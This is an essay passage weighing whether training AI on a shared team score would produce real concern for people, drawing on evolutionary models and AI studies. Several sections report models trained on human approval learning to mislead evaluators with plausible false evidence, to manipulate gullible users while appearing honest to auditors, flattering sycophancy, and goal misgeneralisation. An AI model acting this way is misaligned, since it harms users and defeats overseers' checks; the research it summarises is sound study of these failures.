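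Both sides can explain most of the same behaviour, so experimenters had to look for games where the theories predict different choices. According to Colman and Gold, the main theories of coordination predict the same choices whenever one outcome is best for everyone. In a 2014 study, Colman and others used larger games without such an outcome. Team reasoning explained some choices, while others fitted players who assume their partner chooses at random or who choose as though their partner could foresee the choice. Pulford and others (2017) ruled out four of six theories using the Centipede game, in which two players take turns to cooperate or defect. Experiments can therefore narrow down how people reason, but only in games unlike those in which machines usually learn teamwork.

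### When the person gives the marks

When the AI's return is the cook's verdict, the AI can treat her as a means without having a hidden goal, because influencing her is a direct way to raise its score.

Two experiments from 2024 showed this in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on tasks with known right answers. Developers usually want correct answers, but human evaluators can only approve answers that look correct to them. Asking people about every answer is expensive, so the model trains on scores from an automatic system that imitates the evaluators.

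Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They tried two scorers, one trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments and one trained on general comparisons of chatbot answers. They trained a second small model to write programs. Its scorer ran only the two simplest tests for each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

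Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and scorer | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer for arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
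| Questions, general scorer | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators made more mistakes on programs from after training even though they spent slightly longer on them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The question-answering model had become better at inventing plausible evidence and defending a wrong answer consistently. The programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to check by reading. One of them passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, while a clearer program from before training passed 58.3 per cent.

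None of this shows that the models wanted to mislead anyone. Training made whatever people tended to approve more common, and habits of writing would be enough to explain the results. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Detectors that work on flaws that researchers trained in deliberately may therefore miss those that training produced by accident, though studying a model's internal activity may eventually reveal its motives.

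Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, and alternated between collecting rated conversations and training on them.

The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice about risky choices, and politics. At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted its support, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also nudged undecided users towards harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

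Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users gullible. The rest gave better ratings for sensible advice. If each user rewarded only one kind of reply, a model that gave everyone sensible advice would get 98 thumbs-up from every 100 users, and a model that instead told the gullible ones what they wanted to hear, while giving the rest sensible advice, would get 100. That small difference was enough for the model to learn to recognise the gullible users and encourage their harmful plans, while it continued to treat the others well.

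Someone checking the model's behaviour could easily miss this. A random sample of 50 users would contain no gullible ones about 36 per cent of the time, and in those samples the model would look like a kind and honest adviser. There was also no difference between this model and the original on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them without good reason.

The researchers tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Mixing in safety training made some models look better on standard tests without making them much less harmful.

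Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice, so it doesn't prove that the model was scheming. But if training can lead a model to express concern while behaving harmfully, such expressions are weak evidence of concern, even when the user never sees them.

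All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose their weaknesses. The models were small by current standards, though training a larger one, with 27 billion parameters, produced similar behaviour. The result is therefore better evidence of what training on such a reward can produce than of how often commercial chatbots manipulate people.

### Sycophancy outside the laboratory

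In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

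Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model was sycophantic even though OpenAI's guidelines prohibited sycophancy. The incident shows that a developer can specify the behavior it wants and still train a model that behaves differently. It doesn't show that the model had goals, because a habit of agreeing would have produced the same replies.

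In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

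In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs that harm had actually occurred, users who regretted sending messages written by Claude gave lower ratings than average, but users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ones. Most of the users in the second group still held those beliefs, so they didn't know of any harm to mark Claude down for.

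Ratings like these don't necessarily make a model worse, because developers process them before training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of model developers use to score replies in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over people's judgements, then had the preference model pick the best reply from samples of different sizes. The share of harmful picks changed little as the samples grew. Unlike the users, who apparently liked such replies, the preference model didn't favour them, but it didn't reliably reject them either.

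A sycophantic AI can also harm people who never use it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, yet they trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. Its replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. A reward based only on the user's rating gives no weight to that person's interests.

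However, pleasant behaviour isn't always a sign of manipulation. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that tests for sycophancy may penalise validation and a positive tone, even though these also help people listen to someone who disagrees with them. In their experiment, participants who compared replies with equivalent substance preferred the more receptive ones and thought users would be more likely to listen to them. A warm reply could come from concern, a wish for approval or habit, so removing the warmth wouldn't remove a bad motive.

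### Rewarding welfare instead of approval

A supporter of the kinship argument can fairly reply that these experiments rewarded the wrong thing. A mother who gives her child sweets whenever he asks may win his approval, but kin selection favours care that helps him survive and reproduce. If a machine learned to flatter people because it was rewarded for their approval, perhaps it should be rewarded for their welfare instead.

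Wen and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Models trained on actual rather than apparent correctness gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. But each of those tasks had an answer key that the model couldn't influence, and there is no such key for how well a person's life is going.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that chatbot companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a man she is interested in. She is comforted each time the chatbot tells her he is probably just busy, but after several weeks this reassurance may have kept her from facing the truth, a harm that no rating of a single reply would reveal.

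They suggest several ways to measure what happens to her. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as offering support without endorsing a doubtful belief. Training another model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out takes more work. Comparing whole conversations by their results, such as whether people later regret what they did, takes the most.

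The proxy scores can fail in the same ways as approval. A model can learn to produce the right features without helping anyone, or find conversations that the predictor wrongly expects to end well. Much the same happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where models were rewarded for answers that looked correct but weren't. *CollabLLM*'s judge, which scores how engaging a conversation was, has a similar weakness.

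Waiting for actual results avoids some of these errors but gives the machine much less to learn from. If a user exchanges 200 messages with it and answers one question a month later, it is hard to tell which of the machine's replies affected her answer, and a new job or an illness in the meantime may have affected it too.

A technique called potential-based shaping can help with the delay. The machine gains points when the predicted result improves and loses points when it worsens. If the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.4, the machine gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, then loses the remaining 0.4 when the conversation ends. The total is −0.5 whatever happens in between, so the extra points can speed up learning without changing which policy earns the most. But as Anderson and colleagues note, shaping doesn't determine what counts as a good result.

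Asking people about their lives also makes them judges again, though better informed ones. The machine could get better answers by improving people's lives or by changing how people see their lives. Sharma and colleagues' findings suggest that asking about regret would catch many of the messages people wished they hadn't sent. It would miss most of the false beliefs, because people don't regret a false belief they still hold. For example, a machine that convinced the cook that her sister was plotting against her might still get an excellent rating from her a month later.

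Measures that don't depend on her opinion, such as her health, income or sleep, are harder to influence by persuasion, but they leave out more of what matters to her. A machine rewarded for her sleep might discourage her from having a baby, and one rewarded for her income might talk her out of becoming a teacher. Combining many measures would make such mistakes less likely, but someone would still have to decide how much each one counts.

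Anderson and colleagues would let the user make part of that decision. She could choose whether the chatbot simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with her or challenges her, and she could always overrule it. They accept that this leaves some paternalism, since defaults and labels can steer people too. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-meaning machine can disempower people by substituting its values for theirs. A good measure of welfare would therefore have to respect what someone values without assuming that everything she approves of is good for her.

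Even an imperfect measure could be much better than approval. It would give the machine a reason to disagree with the user when agreement would hurt her, and regular checks could catch some of the harm that ratings miss. People could benefit from this without knowing the machine's motive.

If the measure were perfect, the cook would be equally well off with a machine that cared about her or one that cared only about the measure, as long as the measurements continued. Either machine would protect her from the hot oil, keep her on when losing the job would hurt her too much, and tell her when she was making a mistake. If the measurements stopped when she left the kitchen, only the machine that cared about her would have a reason to help her up if she fell on the ice.

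## Why kinship produced concern in animals, and whether training would do the same

Kinship led some animals to care about their relatives, but others help just as much with no sign of caring. A worker ant will die defending her sisters, but she probably has no idea how any of them is doing. So a stake in another's success doesn't always produce concern, and whether a shared reward would produce it in an AI depends on what else led some animals to care.

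### How people recognise a sibling

People have to rely on cues to tell who their relatives are, like the bird that feeds any chick gaping in its nest. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) looked for the cues people use to recognize their brothers and sisters.

They proposed that the mind keeps an estimate of relatedness for each familiar person and bases it on two cues. One is seeing your mother care for a newborn, which is a sign that the baby is probably your sibling. Younger siblings can't have seen their older siblings as newborns, so they rely on the other cue, the number of years they lived with someone while growing up. A child couldn't learn from experience which cues go with relatedness, because it would already have to know who its relatives were. The researchers conclude that selection must have built the cues in.

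In the part of the study on altruism, 154 people aged 16 to 21 answered questions about their siblings, giving 287 sibling pairs. They reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and rated from 0 to 6 how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. The researchers added the two numbers, and counted the newborn cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother.

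| | Newborn cue present | Newborn cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling pairs | 102 | 185 |
| Average altruism score | 8.49 | 6.97 |
| Correlation between years lived together and altruism | About 0 | 0.41 |

People who had the newborn cue were highly altruistic toward the sibling however long they had lived together. Without the cue, altruism rose with the years they had lived together and took 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. Disgust at the thought of incest followed much the same pattern, which suggests that a single estimate of relatedness affects both.

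The evidence consists only of correlations between people's own reports. Siblings who grew up together may do each other more favours because they see each other more often, though that can't easily explain why answers about donating a kidney also correlated with years lived together. A later study, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, found mixed effects of living together on attitudes to incest.

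### What adoption shows

If cues produce concern, people should also come to care about non-relatives who provide the same cues. Lieberman and colleagues studied 22 pairs in which the participant knew that an older sibling was a step-sibling or adopted. Altruism still rose with the number of years the pair had lived together (r = 0.38). *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also reports that living together matters more than genetic relatedness.

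Beliefs about relatedness matter too. When Lieberman and colleagues analyzed all the younger siblings, these beliefs predicted altruism better than years lived together did, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.12 after controlling for the other factor. Years lived together were mostly the better predictor of disgust at incest.

Adoptive parents are the clearest example. They feed the baby, hear it cry and carry it around at night, and most come to love it although they know it isn't related to them. Parents who learn after ten years that a hospital gave them the wrong baby rarely stop loving the child they raised.

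This helps the kinship argument in one way, because a machine's concern might likewise not depend on the score that produced it. But it also means the cue determines who receives the concern. After training with programs, a machine that came to care about "whoever is at the other end of the counter" might care as much about a second machine as about the cook.

The concern may also be narrow. In the 2007 study, how many years people had lived with a sibling was unrelated to how generous they considered themselves in general. Growing up with a sibling seems to make people kinder to that sibling without making them kinder to everyone.

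### Selection on motives

The cues explain whom people care about, but not why selection would favour motives over fixed rules, such as "give the smaller one half your food". *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives* (Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues, 2009) studies this by letting selection act on what animals want instead of on what they do.

In the example Akçay gives in his slides *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses*, one capuchin monkey has apples and another has carrots. Each decides how much food to give the other. If monkey 1 gives a₁ and receives a₂, its growth for the day could be

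u₁ = √a₂ − a₁²

Whatever it receives, it grows most if it gives nothing. But the monkeys don't pursue growth directly. Each tries to increase an inner sense of reward, which for monkey 1 is

x₁ = u₁ × u₂ᵝ

The exponent β is inherited and measures regard for the other monkey. At β = 0 a monkey values only its own growth, and at β = 1 it values both monkeys' growth equally. The two monkeys adjust their gifts until neither can increase its sense of reward. Selection then favours the values of β that led to the most growth.

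If both monkeys have β = 0, neither gives anything and both get 0. If both have β = 1, each gives about 0.40 and gets 0.47, the most both can get. Selection settles at β = 0.32, where each gives about 0.19 and gets 0.40.

Regard for the other monkey survives because the other monkey gives less when it receives less. At the stable point, if a monkey gives slightly less, its partner reduces its own giving by about a third as much. For each unit the monkey withholds, it saves 0.37 and loses 0.37 from its partner's smaller gift, so it gains nothing overall. If it gave nothing, it would end up receiving nothing.

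Akçay and colleagues find that regard for others can evolve without kinship or any special group structure. It is more likely to evolve when the partners' contributions make each other more valuable. For example, one bird may achieve little against a hawk unless a second bird helps drive it off. Feeding chicks is different, because a meal from one parent makes a meal from the other less necessary.

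Most animals that help their relatives also respond to how those relatives treat them, so the two influences are hard to separate. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, combine them in a model where an animal copies its partner's last move with probability ρ and otherwise does what it prefers. Cooperation spreads when

b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ)

With r = 1/2 and ρ = 0, this is Hamilton's rule, and the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The threshold is the same with r = 0 and ρ = 1/2. When both are 1/2, the benefit must be more than 1.25 times the cost. Some of the kindness between siblings may therefore have evolved because they respond to each other, and not only because they are related.

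A team score removes the conflict that makes regard for a partner useful in the monkey model. Suppose both monkeys always grew by the same amount, u. The sense of reward would then be u × uᵝ, which is greatest when u is greatest, whatever the value of β. A selfish monkey and a devoted one would behave identically, so selection would not favor either. In this model, regard evolves because the two payoffs differ and the partner responds to how it is treated. In a common-payoff game the payoffs are always the same, so a designer who removes every conflict from training may also remove the pressure that could have produced concern.

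### When a motive costs less than a list of habits

Akçay and colleagues' monkeys can inherit only a level of regard. If they could also inherit a fixed habit, such as "always give 0.19", selection might favour the habit. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines this possibility.

In their game, each of two players chooses a number, and player i receives

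aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ)

A higher choice by one player helps the other when κ is positive and hurts the other when κ is negative. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff plus α times its partner's. Earlier researchers had shown that, if players know each other's α, evolution settles at α = κ/(2 − κ). When κ = 0.5, α is 1/3, which is mild altruism. When κ = −0.5, α is −0.2, which is spite, a willingness to lose something to make the other player lose more.

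DiGiovanni and colleagues add players that always choose the same number whatever their partner is like. Altruism and spite are then no longer the only stable outcomes. If working out the best reply also lowers a player's payoff even slightly, altruism is not stable in a single game, and the only stable strategy is to always make the choice two selfish players would make.

The result can change when players face several games. A player that relies on habits needs a separate one for each game, but a general preference works in all of them. In simulations with two games, preferences such as altruism took over once the penalty for each separate habit was about 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out a reply. The researchers accept that this might seem unrealistically large, but argue that having to learn a new habit for every situation, and recognise when to use it, could justify a penalty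 that large.

Preferences that win in this way can be altruistic or spiteful, depending on the mix of games. When half the games had κ = 0.5 and half had κ = −0.5, the players became slightly altruistic. But when most games were mildly cooperative, with κ = 0.05, and about one in ten was strongly competitive, with κ = −0.75, the players became spiteful. If something similar happens in training, a few harshly competitive tasks could strongly affect an AI's attitude to others.

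DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their model may apply to reinforcement learning, because engineers often penalise complicated policies and neural networks seem to favour simple functions. Agents that train together might therefore develop altruism or spite, if their tasks fit the model's assumptions. One assumption is that players know each other's preferences, but a person can't easily know a neural network's.

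Relying on many separate habits is also probably easier for a machine than for an animal. A genome can't contain instructions for every situation an animal will meet, so selection has to rely on general drives and learning. Training adjusts a network's parameters directly and can store a great many habits in them. A machine that works in thousands of different kitchens may still do better with a general goal than with thousands of habits, but that goal could be "serve meals", which is simpler than "serve meals and look after the cook". The need for a compact motive is therefore a reason to expect goals instead of habits, but not a reason to expect concern for people over interest in the score.

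### Foragers who needed each other

The closest biological counterpart of a team score comes from a theory about early humans. In 2012 the psychologist Michael Tomasello and others proposed the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that our ancestors came to depend on finding food together. Someone who can't bring down large game alone needs a partner for every hunt, and if the partner falls ill, both may go hungry. According to the hypothesis, people therefore came to care about how their partners fared. Tomasello and his colleagues also proposed that later, as groups grew and competed with each other, people extended this concern to everyone who shared their group's customs.

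The logic resembles Hamilton's rule. Let s be how much the helper gains when the partner gains 1. The helper then gains overall from helping when sb > c, even if the two are unrelated. Hare, Blossey and Reeve (2018), in *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics*, derive a rule with the same structure for altruism towards other species, when that altruism also benefits the helper or its kin.

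Experiments with children fit the hypothesis. Three-year-olds share a reward more equally when they work together to get it than when they get it by luck, while chimpanzees show no such difference.

If the hypothesis is right, a stake that comes only from joint work can produce real concern, and the kitchen's team score is much more promising than it has looked so far. There are several objections, though.

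The most direct objection is that needing someone doesn't require caring about them. Flowers give nectar to bees because bees carry their pollen, but flowers don't care about bees. A forager could feed a sick partner for the same reason he mends his spear. This attitude would also change with circumstances. Suppose the helper loses 1 by sharing food and the partner gains 3, and let s be the helper's stake in the partner's gain. If the partner is hard to replace and s is 0.4, sharing is worth 1.2 to the helper, which is more than he loses. If another partner is available and s falls to 0.1, sharing is worth only 0.3, and a forager who helped only out of self-interest would stop.

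Supporters can answer that people choose their partners. Someone who will abandon you once you become a burden is a poor companion on a dangerous hunt. If people can tell a devoted partner from a calculating one, they will invite the devoted one more often, so real concern benefits a person more than prudence does. This is plausible for people who live together for years and know each other's histories. It's much less plausible in training, where the machine's partner is usually a fixed program that has no way to reject it, and the engineers pick the machine with the best score.

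Concern may instead have come before joint foraging. Akçay lists capuchins and marmosets alongside humans as species with motives to help others, and marks chimpanzees as uncertain. Neither monkey lives by hunting large game in teams, but marmosets raise their young cooperatively. Early foragers may therefore have extended an attachment that evolved for infants to include their partners. They were also often related to the people they hunted with, so it is hard to tell how much their dependence on each other contributed to concern by itself.

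If joint foraging created concern from nothing, training an AI on a team score might do the same. But if foraging redirected a concern that mothers already had for their babies, a machine trained from scratch has no such concern to redirect. Motives leave few traces in the archaeological record, so we may never be able to test decisively between these accounts, but the second requires selection to change less.

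### Other traits that could do the work of kindness

Nate Soares argues that training is unlikely to produce kindness even if it rewards kind behaviour. People are kind, he says, because kinder ancestors left more descendants, presumably by earning more trust and forming better alliances. But adopting some of an ally's goals is only one way to do this. An agent could also build a reputation for honesty, have a mind that its allies can easily read, or merge with them completely.

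Models of how preferences evolve support him on this. In work by Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020), individuals act as if they had several motives, including self-interest, regard for other members of their group, and a "Kantian" motive to do what would be best if everyone did the same. A Kantian player helps in a prisoner's dilemma because both players do better if both help than if neither does, so it needs no sympathy for its partner. A Kantian machine that can't slip on ice would also have nothing to gain from a rule that everyone should help those who fall, if it judges each rule by its own payoff, as players in these models do.

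Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies how social instincts arise in the brain, agrees that engineers shouldn't hope to get a kind AI by imitating evolution and letting many agents compete until the cooperative ones win. But he points out that Soares's opponents don't propose this. Many of them support shard theory, which says that people learn their values during their lifetimes, as different experiences strengthen different values. On this view, training should be compared to childhood, and evolution matters only because it supplied the child's innate drives.

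A reviewer of most of the main essays on shard theory calls the plan to recreate the pressures that made our ancestors kind doomed, because it could go wrong in many ways. The plan is also unnecessary, since someone who understood how kindness works in the brain could build something similar without recreating those pressures.

These replies leave room for hope that kind machines can be built, but they don't rescue the analogy with kinship. If training is compared to childhood, the return corresponds to the child's innate drives, such as distress when someone nearby is crying or pleasure in company. A team score is a poor substitute for those drives because it is like a single drive that responds only to food.

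### The details of human kindness

Soares next argues that human kindness consists of many details that could have been different, such as how much of another person's goals we adopt, how long we are patient with them, what we count as cheating, and how we protect ourselves from people who only pretend to need help. A mind that differed greatly in these details might be nothing like what we call kind. He adds that power corrupts people in familiar ways, but might corrupt an AI in a way nobody thought to guard against.

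One reply is that kindness occurs often and reliably in nature, so it can't depend on too many accidents. Parental care, for example, evolved separately in birds and mammals. This is a fair answer to the idea that concern of any kind is a fluke. It is less convincing as an argument about kindness to people, because the care that evolved repeatedly is mostly care for the animal's own young, such as a lion's care for its cubs.

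Supporters of shard theory can also point out that nearly all children grow up to care about somebody, although their families, languages and schools differ widely. If learning from crude rewards leads children to care about others so reliably, perhaps it would do the same for a machine.

But all those children have brains of nearly the same design. Their experience shows that this design produces kindness in many environments, but it is weak evidence about other designs. Byrnes attributes social feelings to innate drives that people with psychopathy lack. Such people may grow up in the same homes and hear the same stories as everyone else, so if he is right, experience without those drives isn't enough to produce social feelings.

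### A different kind of mind

Soares also thinks it plausible that people feel empathy because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. Imagining someone else's pain would then easily cause something like pain in oneself. An AI might represent people in a completely different format from its own states, and might have no single thing that corresponds to pain. It could then predict that a cook will scream when she touches a hot pan without being moved by her pain.

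*Empathy* (2002) proposes a mechanism of this kind, in which perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representations of that state, which then cause bodily responses. The paper links this mechanism to how mothers respond to infants and to how animals predict competitors and predators. Shared representations may therefore make empathy possible without guaranteeing kindness, since an observer can also use them against a rival, as when a boxer feels that his opponent is tiring and hits harder.

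Soares uses AI without empathy as one example of how a different mind could learn something different from the same rewards, but he doesn't claim to have proved that AI will lack empathy. People came to value kindness for its own sake even though selection favoured it only for its results, and an AI might come to value some other useful thing for its own sake, such as a high rating or a tidy counter.

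The shard-theory reviewer treats this as a requirement rather than an objection. If empathy depends on using the same circuits for oneself and others, engineers should build AI that way. The reviewer also expects some of this to happen anyway, because machine learning tends to find shortcuts, and a model of oneself is convenient to reuse. But the shortcut works only if the two minds are alike. A machine that practises with copies of itself could predict them by considering what it would do in their place, but it would learn little about a cook with a sore wrist that way.

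Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks researchers need to find out exactly how people's innate social drives work, and he spends most of his time on this. He thinks copying those drives unchanged into an AI would almost certainly be a bad plan, partly because they may depend on having a human body and growing up in a human family. But understanding them could let engineers design something better suited to a machine. Nobody has yet shown that this research programme will succeed.

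### What reflection might do to it

Soares's last argument is that even if training does produce some kindness, the AI may remove it once it starts to examine its own motives. Its kindness might apply only when it can see a smiling face on camera, for example, and not to people far away. A person who noticed this inconsistency in themselves might decide to care about distant people too, but the AI might decide that the kindness was a mistake and drop it. It might also conclude from game theory that it could get the same benefits without caring about anyone.

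He compares this to someone who enjoys mocking a rival group but has a slight doubt about it. After years of reflection, the person may side with the doubt, even though the enjoyment was much stronger. Small differences in how a mind settles its inner conflicts can greatly change what it ends up valuing.

Byrnes strongly agrees that this could go wrong. The reviewer is more hopeful and replies that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would avoid changes it expects to destroy that value. Hinton's argument about the mother is the same, and it applies only to a value the agent already approves of. The reviewer accepts that getting an agent to approve of a new value is probably difficult, and a weak concern that appeared during training on a team score might never gain that approval.

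### Starting from human text

Soares's argument fits a machine that learns everything from its reward, as the Overcooked agents did. But before developers train a chatbot on any reward, they train its network to predict an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. That writing includes letters between parents and children, nurses' advice, novels, and arguments about what people owe each other. To predict how a kind person will reply to a frightened friend, the network has to learn a lot about what kind people notice and do.

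This greatly weakens the point about details. An AI wouldn't have to invent its own rules about patience or cheating, because human writing is full of ours. One participant in the debate over Soares's argument argues that aliens would probably never think of the shape of a human body by themselves, but any who dealt with us would soon have a concept of it. Human values may be similar, in that a network that learns from human writing will probably represent them even if almost no other process would lead to them.

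However, a network can represent concern without having it. A novelist can write a devoted mother and a poisoner equally well, and pretraining rewards a network for predicting both. Text contains the words people wrote when they felt empathy, but not the mechanism that produces empathy in them, and a network can learn to predict those words without feeling or wanting anything similar.

Pretraining could reduce how much further training has to change the network. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, a simple strategy has an advantage over a complicated one. For a network that starts from nothing, concern for a person is complicated because it requires some idea of what is good for her. If pretraining has already given the network that idea, a fairly small change might make the network act on it. Training that rewards considerate behaviour could then strengthen the habits of a considerate character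 the network can already imitate, including habits that never came up in that training. One such habit might be fetching the cook some cold water.

Human writing also contains flatterers and con artists, so a network trained on it can imitate them as readily as it imitates kind people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings had also started from human text, including examples of kindness, but it still learned to encourage harmful plans.

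Much therefore depends on which character the reward selects. A team score selects a good colleague, and in human writing good colleagues often care about each other. That is a reason to expect more concern from a team score when the machine starts from human text. But human writing also contains ruthless managers who get excellent results, and a score that counts only meals doesn't distinguish them from caring colleagues unless one produces more meals than the other.

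An experiment could help to separate the influence of human text from that of the shared score. Researchers could train two machines on the same team score, one starting from scratch and the other already trained on human text, and test both in situations like the cook's burned hand, where helping loses points. They would also need to test the second machine before it trained on the score. If it already fetched the water then and continued to do so afterwards, its concern, or whatever habit resembled concern, would have come from the text, and training on the score would only have left it in place. If it began to fetch the water only after training on the score, that would be much better evidence for the kinship argument, because the score did not reward fetching it.

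## What happens to learned concern outside the training game

Suppose training on the team score has worked, and the kitchen machine now gives some weight to the cook's welfare for its own sake. For the kinship argument to succeed, that concern also has to last when the machine goes to work elsewhere. Four things may change at that point:

- Nobody computes the reward any more.
- The machine no longer needs the person in order to succeed.
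- The people it affects were never its teammates.
- Engineers continue to train it, but with a different reward.

All four can happen together, for example if the restaurant sells the machine to a hospital that retrains it every month. But each threatens concern in a different way, so concern could survive one and not another.

### When nobody computes the reward

When training ends, a network's parameters (its adjustable values) stay as they are, so it will respond to a given input next year as it does today. McKee and colleagues' prosocial agents, for instance, kept leaving people's coins alone after the reward for doing so stopped. Parental love also outlasts the pressure that produced it. A woman whose only son can't have children still loves him, although her love can no longer help pass on her genes.

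However, what stays fixed is a disposition, which needs a trigger, just as salt needs water to dissolve. Suppose the network adds up a few cues and makes the machine help when the total passes 1. A cry of pain counts for 0.7, an apron for 0.6 and the sight of the stove for 0.3. When the cook burns herself at work, the total is 1.6 and the machine fetches water. When she slips on the ice in her winter coat and cries out, the total is 0.7, so the machine keeps putting out the bins instead of helping her, even though its parameters haven't changed. Real networks combine far more cues in less tidy ways, but they can fail for the same reason.

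The wording of a situation can greatly change what a language model does. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and a game in which players contribute to a shared fund. Each game came in a neutral version and in three versions with a moral story. In one story, two rival companies train chatbots, and each can respect its users' privacy or violate it. If there are 100 customers and both companies respect privacy, they get 50 each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, the scandal leaves only 60 customers, or 30 each.

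In the main experiments the opponent always cooperated or always defected, so a model got nothing in return for choosing the moral option. With the same parameters, GPT-4o cooperated 20.1 per cent of the time in the neutral games and 68.1 per cent when there was a moral story. All nine models cooperated more with a moral story, but their rates still ranged from 7.9 to 76.3 per cent. Outside these games, people in trouble don't usually explain that their welfare is at stake. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

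### The coin at the end of the level

A machine may also act skilfully in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

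The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward described. An agent that fell into a pit would do less harm, because it wouldn't be competently pursuing a goal.

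The reward was correctly given only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, going right brought the same reward as going to the coin, so training reinforced both equally, and going right was apparently easier to learn. According to Langosco and colleagues, the problem needs two conditions. The training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and the goal must have a stand-in that matches it in training but not later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, although that doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the stand-in.

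The agent's network had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. To find out whether the agent was heading for the end wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving behind the spot that the critic rated highest. So the two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. A network could likewise contain a good estimate of how the cook is doing, and even rate situations higher when she is well, while something else determines what the machine does.

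Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of it. The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the game, though. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

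Later work also showed how easily a score that looks like partial success can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels with moved coins, but a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The paper's alternative agent, which kept learning from the new levels without receiving any reward there, turned back for coins it had passed.

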